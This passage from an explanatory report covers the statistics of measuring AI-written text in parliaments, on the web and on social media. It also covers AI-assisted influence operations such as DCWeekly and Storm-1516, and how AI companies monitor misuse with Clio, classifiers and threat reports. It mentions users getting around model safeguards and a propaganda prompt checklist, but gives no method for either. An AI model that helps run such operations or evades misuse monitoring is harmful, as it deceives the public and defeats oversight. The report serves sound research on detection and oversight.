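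All or nearly all of the earliest flags are false positives. If we take their rates as the false-positive rates and assume that the detector catches all AI text, then at least about 13% of UK statements and 9% of Swedish motions in the latest period contain some AI text. For whole texts, the lower bounds are about 2% and 6%. Which parliament uses AI more therefore depends on whether we count texts with some AI text or only whole texts. British offices may use AI more often for single passages, and Swedish ones for whole drafts. The UK statements also have more paragraphs than the AI texts used in training, and each extra paragraph is another chance of a flag.

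Suvanto and colleagues searched the texts for the names of AI tools and found no statement or motion that disclosed AI use. The bounds still depend on the assumption that parliamentary style has not drifted towards AI vocabulary since 2021. This assumption seems safer for the Swedish whole-text figure, which rose from almost zero to over 6%, than for the small UK figure.

### Complaints, press releases and job adverts

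In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of text that a model wrote or substantially modified in four other kinds of public writing. They applied their word-frequency estimator to 687,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 537,000 company press releases, 304 million job adverts from LinkedIn and 16,000 press releases from United Nations country teams.

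| Collection | Before ChatGPT | During 2023 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 1.5% | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Press releases on Newswire | 2–3% | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | 2–3% | 16.4% (December) | about 16% (September 2024) |
| Job adverts by small firms | 0–2% | 6–10% (July) | 5–10% (October 2023) |
| UN press releases | – | 10.1% (third quarter) | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |

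The pre-ChatGPT figures come from the same kinds of text and are small compared with the later ones, so the rise is real. Liang reports in his dissertation that estimates for press releases with a known AI share were within 3.3 percentage points of that share. As with the peer reviews, this test doesn't measure errors from using the wrong reference model.

Across job adverts from firms of all sizes, 3% to 4% of the text involved AI, hardly more than the false signal. In adverts from small firms founded after 2015, the share reached 10% to 15% in some professions.

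Differences between smaller groups are less reliable. Between January and August 2024, the estimate for complaints was 29.2% in Arkansas and 2.6% in West Virginia, while California and New York, with far more complaints, were both close to 17%. Estimates for small states have more sampling error, and a firm that files the same template for many clients could shift them considerably. The estimated share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people have degrees (19.9%) than in other areas (17.4%). Liang and colleagues see this as a sign that AI may help people who find formal writing hard. The gap is small enough that pre-existing differences in how people write could also explain it.

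### Whether growth stopped in 2024

In most of these collections, the estimated share rose quickly in 2023 and then levelled off. Liang and colleagues suggest that most people who wanted to use AI may already have been using it, or that newer models' text may have become harder to tell from human writing. The job adverts can't be used to choose between these explanations, since those data end in October 2023, and the UN figure was still rising.

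Later evidence from the web favours the second explanation. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an open version of Pangram on 490,000 English pages from 2021 to 2026 and counted typical AI words, such as "delve", "crucial" and "tapestry". On pages published since ChatGPT's release, these words were about as common in early 2026 as in early 2024, at roughly 26 per 10,000 words. Over the same two years, em dashes became twice as common, and the share of pages flagged on .com sites rose from 3.8% to 9.4%. Tracking only the AI words would have missed this continued spread of AI text.

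Visokay and colleagues found that the share of web pages with AI text grew faster over time, rising by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. If the share among new pages had stopped rising in late 2023, growth in the share among all pages should have slowed as AI pages accumulated, unless pages were also replaced faster. A plateau may have come later, since Visokay and colleagues cite counts by Graphite that show a roughly stable share among new English articles from early 2025 to early 2026. These findings don't rule out saturation among companies that issue press releases.

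The two web studies found change in the same direction but at different levels. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of English pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 33% for pages only in English a month later, using the same web archive and open detector. Correcting the 10% for errors raises it only to about 13%. Most of the gap probably comes from the detector threshold each study used. Pew Research Center, which published the lower figure, chose a threshold that flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues used one that flagged 4.5% of older pages in English, so it probably also catches much lighter AI editing. The lower figure is also a share of all pages, old and new. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% were flagged, but only 10% to 15% of pages have a date.

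### Posts, accounts and views

Suppose 1,000 people write nine posts each and ten automated accounts publish 100 AI posts each. AI posts are then 10% of all posts, but AI accounts are about 1% of all accounts. If each human post gets 50 views and each AI post gets 5, AI posts receive about 1% of the views. If one AI post gets another 450,000 views, the AI share of views rises to about half, while the AI shares of posts and accounts stay the same.

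The share of posts matters to moderators, who have to deal with the volume, and to companies that train models on the posts. The share of accounts is the right measure of how many people have taken up AI. The share of views is needed to estimate how much AI text readers see and how much it could influence them.

Account figures need particular care with false positives, because an active account gets many chances of a false flag. With a false-positive rate f and n posts, the chance of at least one is

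1 − (1 − f)^n

Accounts in the election data averaged eight posts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an account with eight human-written posts has about an 8% chance of having at least one wrongly flagged. Chen and colleagues found at least one flagged text for 5.5% of accounts, so false positives alone could explain that figure.

The definition of an AI account matters too. La Cava and colleagues write that about 2% of active Reddit users are responsible for all the AI text, but this counts every user with at least one comment flagged as AI. Typically, between 10% and 40% of these users' comments were flagged, so most of these users still seem to write most of their comments themselves.

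Few studies have data on views, so researchers use substitutes. On Medium, Sun and colleagues found that articles flagged as AI received 69 likes on average and the others 128. If those averages held in October 2024, when 37% of articles were flagged, the flagged articles received about 24% of the likes. Visokay and colleagues use links to estimate a website's exposure, meaning how much time a person who clicked at random would spend there. The most central sites hold 4% of the pages but 30% of the exposure, and only 11.6% of their pages contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central sites. Weighting by exposure would therefore lower the overall share of pages with AI text from 24% to between 15% and 21%.

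AI text doesn't always get less attention. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of Reddit comments flagged as AI with those of unflagged comments in 102 combinations of community and month. They found no consistent difference in 76, and flagged comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. Some of those 25 are from r/teenagers, in a period that began before ChatGPT was released, so their higher scores may partly reflect false flags.

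Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 misleading posts on X that users had corrected through Community Notes. According to those notes, 7.3% of the posts contained AI-generated content, mostly images and video. These posts tended to come from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral. Part of this pattern may come from how posts enter the data. A post from a small account is unlikely to attract a correction unless it has already spread widely, so the many AI posts that nobody noticed are missing. The 7.3% is therefore a share of the misleading posts that users noticed and corrected, not of all misleading posts or of what people saw.

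## Influence operations: what changes in volume and style reveal

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape what a population believes, usually while hiding who is behind it. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) studies the kind in which one state targets public opinion in another. Commercial firms also run such campaigns for clients.

A high AI share is poor evidence of an influence operation because ordinary people use AI too, as the figures for Medium and Quora show. An operation can also run without AI. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing posts, memes and fake personas, and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024).

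People often use AI openly in politics too. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, journalists, influencers and political consultants, around the 2024 elections there. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks, and many AI depictions were favorable to a candidate. A high AI share in election posts may therefore come from ordinary campaigning.

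A sudden change in how much a source publishes or how it writes is more informative than its level of AI use. The best-documented case is a Russian-linked website that switched to AI in September 2023.

### How DCWeekly switched to AI

DCWeekly.org posed as an American news site, with fictitious journalists. In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, reported that the site belonged to a Russian operation. Most of its articles were filler that made it look genuine. The operators placed more than a dozen invented stories among them, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated an invented story about President Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts.

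In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) downloaded the site's articles after the operation had been identified but before the public knew about it. Their results therefore don't show that anyone could have discovered the site from its text alone.

Before 20 September 2023, the operators copied every article almost word for word from another website, most often the US site The Gateway Pundit or the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that date, searches for phrases from the articles found no matches, although the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched a story published elsewhere on the same day. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Later articles contained other leftovers from the prompts, including scores for how important a story was and a note that the text favoured Republicans.

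Wack and colleagues could date the switch by when the copying stopped, because copied text is easy to recognise. They did not need a detector or an estimate of the AI share. The switch would have been much less obvious at a site whose staff had always written their own articles.

### More articles on more topics

The study covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues left out the two months before the switch, when output had fallen sharply, to avoid exaggerating the increase. They also found a significant jump in weekly output at the switch, but the earlier slump could make that jump look larger than it was. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

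To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that describes each article as a mixture of 28 topics. They then calculated each article's entropy:

entropy = −(sum over topics of p × log p)

where p is the proportion of the article that belongs to a topic. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of zero. With natural logarithms, a split of 92% and 8% between two topics gives 0.28, and a split of 83% and 17% gives 0.46. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it.

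Wack and colleagues interpret this as the site covering more topics, but the average measures how much individual articles mix topics. If a site publishes one article purely about football and another purely about war, the average is zero even though the site covers two topics. The change in sources is better evidence of a wider range. When the operators copied articles, they were limited to outlets that already had the slant they wanted. With a model, they could rewrite a Fox News report or translate a Russian one and add the slant.

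The articles' subjects changed too. A classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 on whether it mentioned guns and whether it mentioned crime. From June to October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. The October articles included coverage of the Hamas attack on Israel, but the increases remained after Wack and colleagues adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They can't tell whether the operators wanted this change or it was a side effect of using AI.

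### Whether the AI articles were less persuasive

Wack and colleagues also ran an experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and identified each article's main claim. Participants read an article, then rated how far they agreed with the claim and how credible they found the website.

Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, and credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, but both differences were within sampling error. The operators therefore seem to have increased their output without a large loss of quality.

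With only ten articles from each period, a few unusually strong or weak ones could hide a modest difference. The experiment measured how people responded to articles the researchers gave them, so it can't show how many people read DCWeekly or changed their minds because of it.

### Comparing thousands of news sites, 2022–2023

While Wack and colleagues followed one site over time, *Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) compared 3,074 English-language news sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Hanley and Durumeric trained a detector on news articles and ran it on 15.46 million articles from these sites. Earlier researchers and a media-rating site had classified the news sites as mainstream or as sources of misinformation.

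| Sites | Flagged, January 2022 | Flagged, May 2023 | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,015 mainstream sites | 0.88% | 1.39% | 0.5 | 57% |
| 1,059 misinformation sites | 0.39% | 2.22% | 1.8 | 474% |

The relative rises suggest that AI use grew eight times as fast on misinformation sites, but they depend heavily on the tiny starting figures. Hanley and Durumeric set their detector to flag about 1% of human articles in a test collection, so many of the flags in January 2022 could be false. If false flags made up 0.3 of the 0.39 percentage points on misinformation sites, and that rate stayed constant, the true rise there would be about twentyfold instead of nearly sixfold. The rise in percentage points would still be 1.8, because subtracting the starting figure removes the false flags. On this measure, the rise on misinformation sites was between three and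 four times the rise on mainstream ones.

Both estimates of the rise are probably too low, since the detector caught only 64% of articles that ChatGPT had rewritten. Hanley and Durumeric call their levels "only rough estimates" and put more weight on the trend. They found an immediate jump of 0.5 points on misinformation sites when ChatGPT came out, and no clear jump on mainstream sites as a whole. The jump was largest on the least popular sites, at 1.7 points for misinformation and 0.8 points for mainstream news, so a site's popularity seems to have mattered as well as its reliability.

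They also searched for phrases typical of ChatGPT's error messages, such as "as an AI language model", and found 570 articles containing them, with the number rising over time. Forbes had the most, and the technology site The Register was also near the top, so some of these articles were probably quoting ChatGPT while reporting on it.

A high share at a single site is only a reason to look more closely. In January 2022 the highest share was 42.5%, at OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics. If OpenSecrets published automated or formulaic reports, they could explain this figure. Mainstream outlets had used report-writing software for years. At the Chinese state-run site China.org.cn, the share rose from 16.3% in January 2022 to 34.9% in April 2023. The first figure predates ChatGPT, so the detector may have been reacting to the site's usual style or to machine translation.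 The increase is more interesting than the level, but it could also come from a change in what the site covers.

These are early figures. They describe the first months of ChatGPT and leave out any misinformation site that started after the lists were compiled.

### False claims and state-linked networks since then

In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for AI text in social media posts, written in many languages, that professional fact-checkers had examined. They flagged a post only if one of their two detectors was certain and the other did not rule AI out. The flagged share rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023.

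They conclude that AI was involved in at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts, because at least 93% of the flags were right in their tests. But at least about half of the texts in those tests were AI-generated, and at a true share of 2%, the error rates from the worst test would leave fewer than a quarter of the flags right. It is safer to treat the 2021 figure as the false-positive rate. The detectors caught about 50% of the AI posts in a social media test, which gives

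(0.0185 − 0.0093) / (0.50 − 0.0093) = 1.9%

This is close to their figure, but it assumes that the false-positive rate did not change between 2021 and 2023.

The results don't show that people who spread falsehoods use AI more than others. In a collection of news articles about US elections, the detectors flagged 3.27% of the fake articles and 2.61% of the real ones. Among X posts about the 2024 US election, the flagged share rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in early November. An influence operation could have caused that rise, but so could official campaigns or enthusiastic supporters.

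The most detailed recent evidence on state-linked networks comes from France. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites belonging to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation. The French government agency VIGINUM and security researchers at Insikt Group had already exposed the sites, just as DCWeekly had been exposed before it was studied.

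Icard and colleagues used a language model to search for traces of prompts and found them in 238 articles (9%), spread across 50 of the 84 sites. One article included a ten-point checklist of instructions that the model writing it had completed, such as removing references to other media, condemning President Macron and writing positively about Putin. Nobody checked the search results against human judgments, but if all the traces are genuine, 9% is a lower bound on the AI share. The true share is probably far higher, since most AI articles contain no such traces.

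The propaganda articles also differed in style from French newspaper articles. On average, 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the newspapers. About 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. The lower share of quotations fits the instruction to remove references to other media. But the two collections differ in purpose as well as in the use of AI, and propaganda written by people may also quote few sources. DCWeekly allows a cleaner comparison because the site and its purpose stayed the same when the method of writing changed.

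Icard and colleagues also tried to identify the model, using the fact that language models tend to change AI text less than human text when rewriting it. Insikt Group had named Meta's Llama 3 family as the likely source, and three models from that family changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles. The difference was even larger for a Mistral model that nobody had suspected. The test therefore supports the view that AI wrote the propaganda, but it can't identify the model with any confidence.

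Volume is easier to measure. According to Quelle and colleagues, the Moscow-based Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles across about 150 web domains in 2024. That is about 65 articles per domain per day, which suggests automation but doesn't show that a language model wrote them. DCWeekly, for example, filled its pages for months by copying. Networks like these also publish a lot of harmless material, so even a reliable estimate of the AI share would not measure how much propaganda they produce.

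### How a large collection hides an operation

All of these studies began with a list of suspect sites or posts. Finding an unknown operation on a large platform is much harder. Suppose a platform has a million posts in a month and 10% of them already involve AI. An operation adds 5,000 AI posts. The share becomes

(100,000 + 5,000) / (1,000,000 + 5,000) = 10.4%

With a million posts, sampling error is only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so the rise would be statistically significant. But an error of half a point in the false-positive rate would produce about the same change. Comparing two months would remove most of a constant error, but ordinary AI use would also grow between them. At the recent rate Visokay and colleagues found for the web, that growth would add about 0.7 points a month, more than the operation adds here.

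Real operations can be even more spread out. Сизов (2026) reports in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* that, according to OpenAI, users in Iran placed about 100 fake articles in at least 20 news outlets. Split evenly among 20 outlets, that would be five articles each, far too few to affect an outlet's AI share.

A smaller group makes the same operation visible. Suppose new accounts normally write 20,000 of the month's posts, 10% of them with AI, and all 5,000 of the operation's posts come from new accounts. The share in this group becomes

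(2,000 + 5,000) / (20,000 + 5,000) = 28%

An increase of 18 points is far larger than any plausible error in a good detector, so it would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove that an operation exists. A company may have launched a tool that helps new users write posts, or many people who write in a second language may have joined. Even if there is an operation, 2,000 of the 7,000 AI posts in the group come from ordinary users.

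The analyst should choose the groups before seeing the results. Someone who tests 1,000 groups using 95% intervals will find about 25 with an unusually high share by chance alone. The analyst should also compare new accounts with accounts that were new in earlier months, because new users may always have used AI more than others.

Narrowing the group even more strengthens the signal but brings the estimate closer to an accusation. Suppose the operation's posts all involve AI and come from 250 accounts with 20 posts each, all about one election issue. The analyst looks only at new accounts that post about this issue and finds 300, including 50 ordinary users who also wrote 20 posts each. If 10% of the ordinary users' posts involve AI, the group's share is 5,100 out of 6,000, or 85%. People who see this figure are likely to suspect all 300 accounts, although 50 have nothing to do with the operation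 and the analyst can't identify them from the estimate.

### Operators who vary their style

An operator can vary the wording so that posts don't resemble one another, or publish less so that volume barely changes. Some researchers therefore look for coordination instead of AI authorship. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) compares sources by features such as repeated rhetorical patterns. It avoids claims about whether AI wrote the text and describes such claims as brittle.

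Tests for coordination also produce false positives. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) planted fictional campaigns among real messages from 195 Telegram channels, so they knew which channels belonged to a campaign. A method that compares the meaning of posts found the loud campaigns easily, even when the wording varied, but quiet ones were harder to detect. Catching 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign meant also flagging about 17% of the ordinary channels. These errors affected more than a quarter of the channels in some political groups and almost none in others. Channels that relay the same news as their neighbours naturally look coordinated.

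In a simulation where language models also wrote the ordinary channels' posts, every method failed because the ordinary posts were already so similar. Real platforms differ from that simulation, but operations may become harder to notice as more people write with AI. The wrongly flagged channels in the simulation included some that had picked up a campaign's message. On a real platform, such a method could flag people as part of an operation when it had only persuaded them.

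### Who is behind an operation, and whether it works

An estimate for a group of texts can point to a possible problem, help date a change or show that one set of sites has changed more than another. Finding out who is responsible takes evidence from outside the text, such as website records, payments or an AI company's data on its own users. OpenAI linked the articles in American outlets to Iran partly because the users wrote their instructions in Persian. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes that campaign and a Russian one.

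Using AI doesn't determine whether an operation deceives people. The false claims about Zelenskyy's yachts would be just as false if a person had written them, and an accurate news summary doesn't become deceptive because a model wrote it. To identify deception, investigators have to check whether the claims are true and whether the authors are who they say they are.

There is even less evidence that anyone was persuaded. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a Russian-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a fake research institute, with papers and the names of real experts who had never agreed to take part. Its posts reached few people. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they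 influence public opinion. DCWeekly's greatest known success, the yacht story, spread because real people repeated it, and counting the AI articles published around it does little to explain why they did.

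## Usage logs at AI companies: measuring misuse in aggregate

Researchers who start from published text have to infer whether a model helped write it, while the company that runs the model knows from the conversations on its servers. The company is less sure what users wanted and what they did with the answer. For example, someone who asks for ten restaurant reviews may be testing a website or preparing to post fakes.

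A company's staff can't read millions of conversations a day, and many users tell chatbots about their health, money or employer. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a model read the conversations and shows analysts only groups of similar ones. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights.

### From conversations to groups

Clio starts with a question, such as what task the user wants done. A model answers it for every conversation in a sample, leaving out private details. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then groups the answers by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest group centre and recalculating the centres, until the centres stop changing.

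Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and a short description. A final check removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information. Analysts see each group's title, description and size. In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can reveal kinds of misuse the company hadn't thought of, because nobody has to specify in advance what to look for. But it only finds patterns that many conversations share, so it would probably miss a single dangerous request.

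### How accurate and how private the groups are

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 ordinary conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, Clio was right 84% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and to the model's tendency to avoid writing such conversations, which made the test data worse.

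Neither result gives the error rate needed to estimate misuse. One set contained only ordinary conversations and the other only harmful ones, so the tests don't show how often an ordinary conversation ends up in a harmful group. In a manual check of 200 real conversations, the model's summaries of long conversations with several topics sometimes left topics out and tended to keep the more harmful requests, which could cause this kind of error.

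For the privacy test, an automated auditor rated how narrowly text from 5,000 real conversations could identify someone. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The auditor was correct on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

The zero comes from far fewer than 5,000 cases, because each description covers many conversations. If each group had 100 conversations, the size Tamkin and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, there would be only 50 descriptions. Zero failures in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

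### From a suspicious group to a banned account

Anthropic tells users in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a particular person's behaviour. That promise covers research, but Tamkin and colleagues explain that for safety work Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff link the results to accounts.

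In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to start sexual role-play. In a third, accounts were reselling access to Claude.

Anthropic says it doesn't automatically ban accounts based on a Clio group alone. Designated staff first read flagged conversations and examine the accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the later steps as working out who is responsible, where the evidence allows, and banning the accounts involved. Human review matters because an honest marketer could have asked for the same keywords as the spammers and landed in their group.

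What counts as misuse also depends on the company's rules. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about politics. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited. A company that allowed campaigning would have counted less misuse in the same conversations.

### Why a misuse rate is hard to measure

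Companies also run classifiers, programs that flag individual conversations as harmful. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's classifiers, which had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes, though some of those conversations may not have broken any rule.

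When misuse is rare, false flags can outnumber real ones, as they probably did for AI comments on Reddit. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations break a rule. A classifier that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest will flag 600 real violations and 4,995 other conversations. If the company assumes a false-positive rate of 0.4% when it corrects this count, it will estimate that 0.27% of conversations break the rule, when the true share is 0.1%. If it assumes 0.6%, its estimate will be negative.

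Researchers studying AI text can measure false positives on writing from before ChatGPT, but chatbots have never had a period with users and no misuse, so someone has to read conversations and judge them. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 points would take about 19,000 innocent conversations, and the example shows that even this precision isn't enough.

Reading a sample of the flagged conversations works better. If staff read 1,000 of the 5,595 flagged conversations and confirm 107 violations, they can estimate that about 600 of the flagged conversations are violations. Allowing for sampling error, that is between 0.05% and 0.07% of all conversations. This estimate is a lower bound because it leaves out violations the classifier missed, and it assumes that the staff judge correctly.

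Adding up the sizes of Clio's harmful-sounding groups would be a poor way to measure misuse. Anthropic warns outside researchers in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that group descriptions often overstate harm. The prompt that produces them slightly favours descriptions of clearly harmful behaviour. Claude also tends to name a problem even when it is minor, so if a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something in nearly all of them.

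Anthropic therefore recommends against using these groups for strong claims about how common a harm is. To measure prevalence, it suggests sorting conversations into fixed categories, including "nothing notable" where it applies. It also points out that the published accuracy figures cover only conversation topics, not judgments about a model's behaviour or a user's feelings.

### What the usage studies count

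The large usage studies published since Clio mostly concern work and everyday life. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Signals, a regular release of statistics on ChatGPT use over time, by region, and in work and private life, but not on misuse. In *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) mapped use of Google's AI products to occupations, tasks and household activities. In a more specialised study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, Claude Code.

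| Study | Material | Some of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million Claude conversations, October 2024 | Business customers |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT conversations, to July 2025 | Business and education accounts, under-18s, logged-out users |
| OpenAI (Signals) | ChatGPT messages, updated regularly | Declared under-18s, people who opted out of having their data used for training |
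| Iscenko and colleagues | 14.7 million interactions, April 2026 | Paid use through Google's programming interface, Google Workspace |

These omissions would affect a misuse rate, because people who plan to break the rules may prefer to stay logged out or opt out of training on their data, and automated operations may run through a programming interface.

The studies also count different units. Suppose 990 ordinary conversations contain four replies each and ten abusive role-plays contain 40 each. Abuse then makes up 1% of conversations but 9% of replies. David Deming, one of the researchers behind the ChatGPT study, writes on his blog, forklightning, that the team classified single messages, with up to ten earlier messages as context, because some people keep one conversation going indefinitely. The categories differ too. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic sorted conversations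 into detailed work tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI used broader activities.

According to a Harvard summary, no member of the ChatGPT research team saw users' messages. This protects users, but it also meant the team couldn't check its classifications against the real conversations, so it checked them on WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. Outside researchers later used WildChat to test questions they wanted to ask about Claude conversations. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

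### Threat reports give cases, not shares

Companies publish their findings on misuse mainly in threat reports, which describe operations one by one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, fraud and influence operations. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but are the most notable and novel it has found.

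Percentages calculated from the cases a company publishes depend on which operations it looked for, found and chose to include. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI's June 2025 threat report, attributes some of its ten cases to China, but that proportion isn't China's share of misuse.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and reported that attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations. But the analysis included only accounts with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. If complex attacks leave more detail, the sample will make the typical banned account look more sophisticated than it was.

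The number of published cases can also rise without any increase in misuse, because the company hired more investigators or received more tips. Calculating a rate of misuse from these cases requires knowing how many accounts the company examined and what fraction of the harmful ones it caught.

### Misuse outside a company's logs

Each company sees only what people do with its own models. By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding operations that seemed to use models from more than one company. One operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it apparently meant to produce with other models. OpenAI could log the prompts but not the videos. If two companies each counted such an operation, adding their totals would count it twice.

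Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a company logging the use. The propaganda sites of Storm-1516 probably used Meta's Llama, and if the operators ran it on their own computers, Meta has no record of it. DCWeekly's operators, who used an OpenAI model, would have been easier to trace. If bans drive operators from monitored services to open-weight models, the misuse rates that companies measure will fall even though the operations continue.

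### Whether outsiders can check the figures

Companies choose which usage data to release, and the computer scientist Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* offers a partial check by counting web visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but visitor numbers don't show what people ask for.

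The AI Observatory combines 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 people agreed to share. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), the work-focused filter from Anthropic's economic reports would remove 48% of these conversations. Harassment or hate appeared in 27.5% of the removed conversations, compared with 5.66% in Anthropic's analysis. If the 5.66% rate also holds for the conversations the filter keeps, the rate across the whole collection is about 16%, nearly three times what an analyst using the filter would report.

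This shows how much a filter can hide, but 16% is not an estimate for chatbots in general. Some of the Observatory's data come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where Tamkin and colleagues found many users testing models' limits, including a large group of requests for abusive content. But people may hold back their most sensitive conversations when they donate data. Anthropic designed its filter for questions about the economy, so leaving out other conversations was reasonable.

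*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, study its data in spring 2026. Each group wrote questions for about 250,000 conversations and received only aggregate answers. They studied collaboration, feelings and productivity, not the rate of misuse. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people break its rules, but otherwise had no say over the findings.

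Anthropic shared most of the groups that described misuse, but withheld details of how users got around its safeguards. The groups it altered or removed, including some with privacy or quality problems, covered 3% to 4.3% of the conversations in each study. That share could be larger than all the serious misuse in the sample, so an outsider couldn't reliably calculate a misuse rate from the rest. The researchers could ask their own questions, but they still depended on Anthropic's sample, model and redactions.

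According to MINT Research, the policy writer Anton Leicht would require AI developers to share detailed usage data with statistical agencies. He wants the data used to track AI's effect on work, but agencies with such access could also check a company's misuse figures.

The main objection is privacy. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) warns that conversation logs aren't anonymous just because names have been removed, since unusual wording can still identify people, and it recommends restricting access. Grouped data carry some risk too. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that private details could leak from a local copy of Clio, and they argue that the Imperial audit doesn't rule out such leaks.

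The objection is much weaker against publishing a single misuse rate. Signals already adds random noise to its statistics to protect individuals, a technique called differential privacy. If a company confirmed 600 violations in a million conversations, adding or subtracting 20 as noise would change the published rate from 0.060% to only 0.062% or 0.058%.

Companies may have less reason to publish a misuse rate than to publish individual cases. A company that improved its classifier from catching 60% of violations to catching 90% would report 50% more violations, even if its users' behavior had not changed. Readers might then mistake the most careful company for the one with the worst users, unless each company also published its rules, its sample and its estimated detection rate.

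## Spoken language: measuring the influence of models on how people talk

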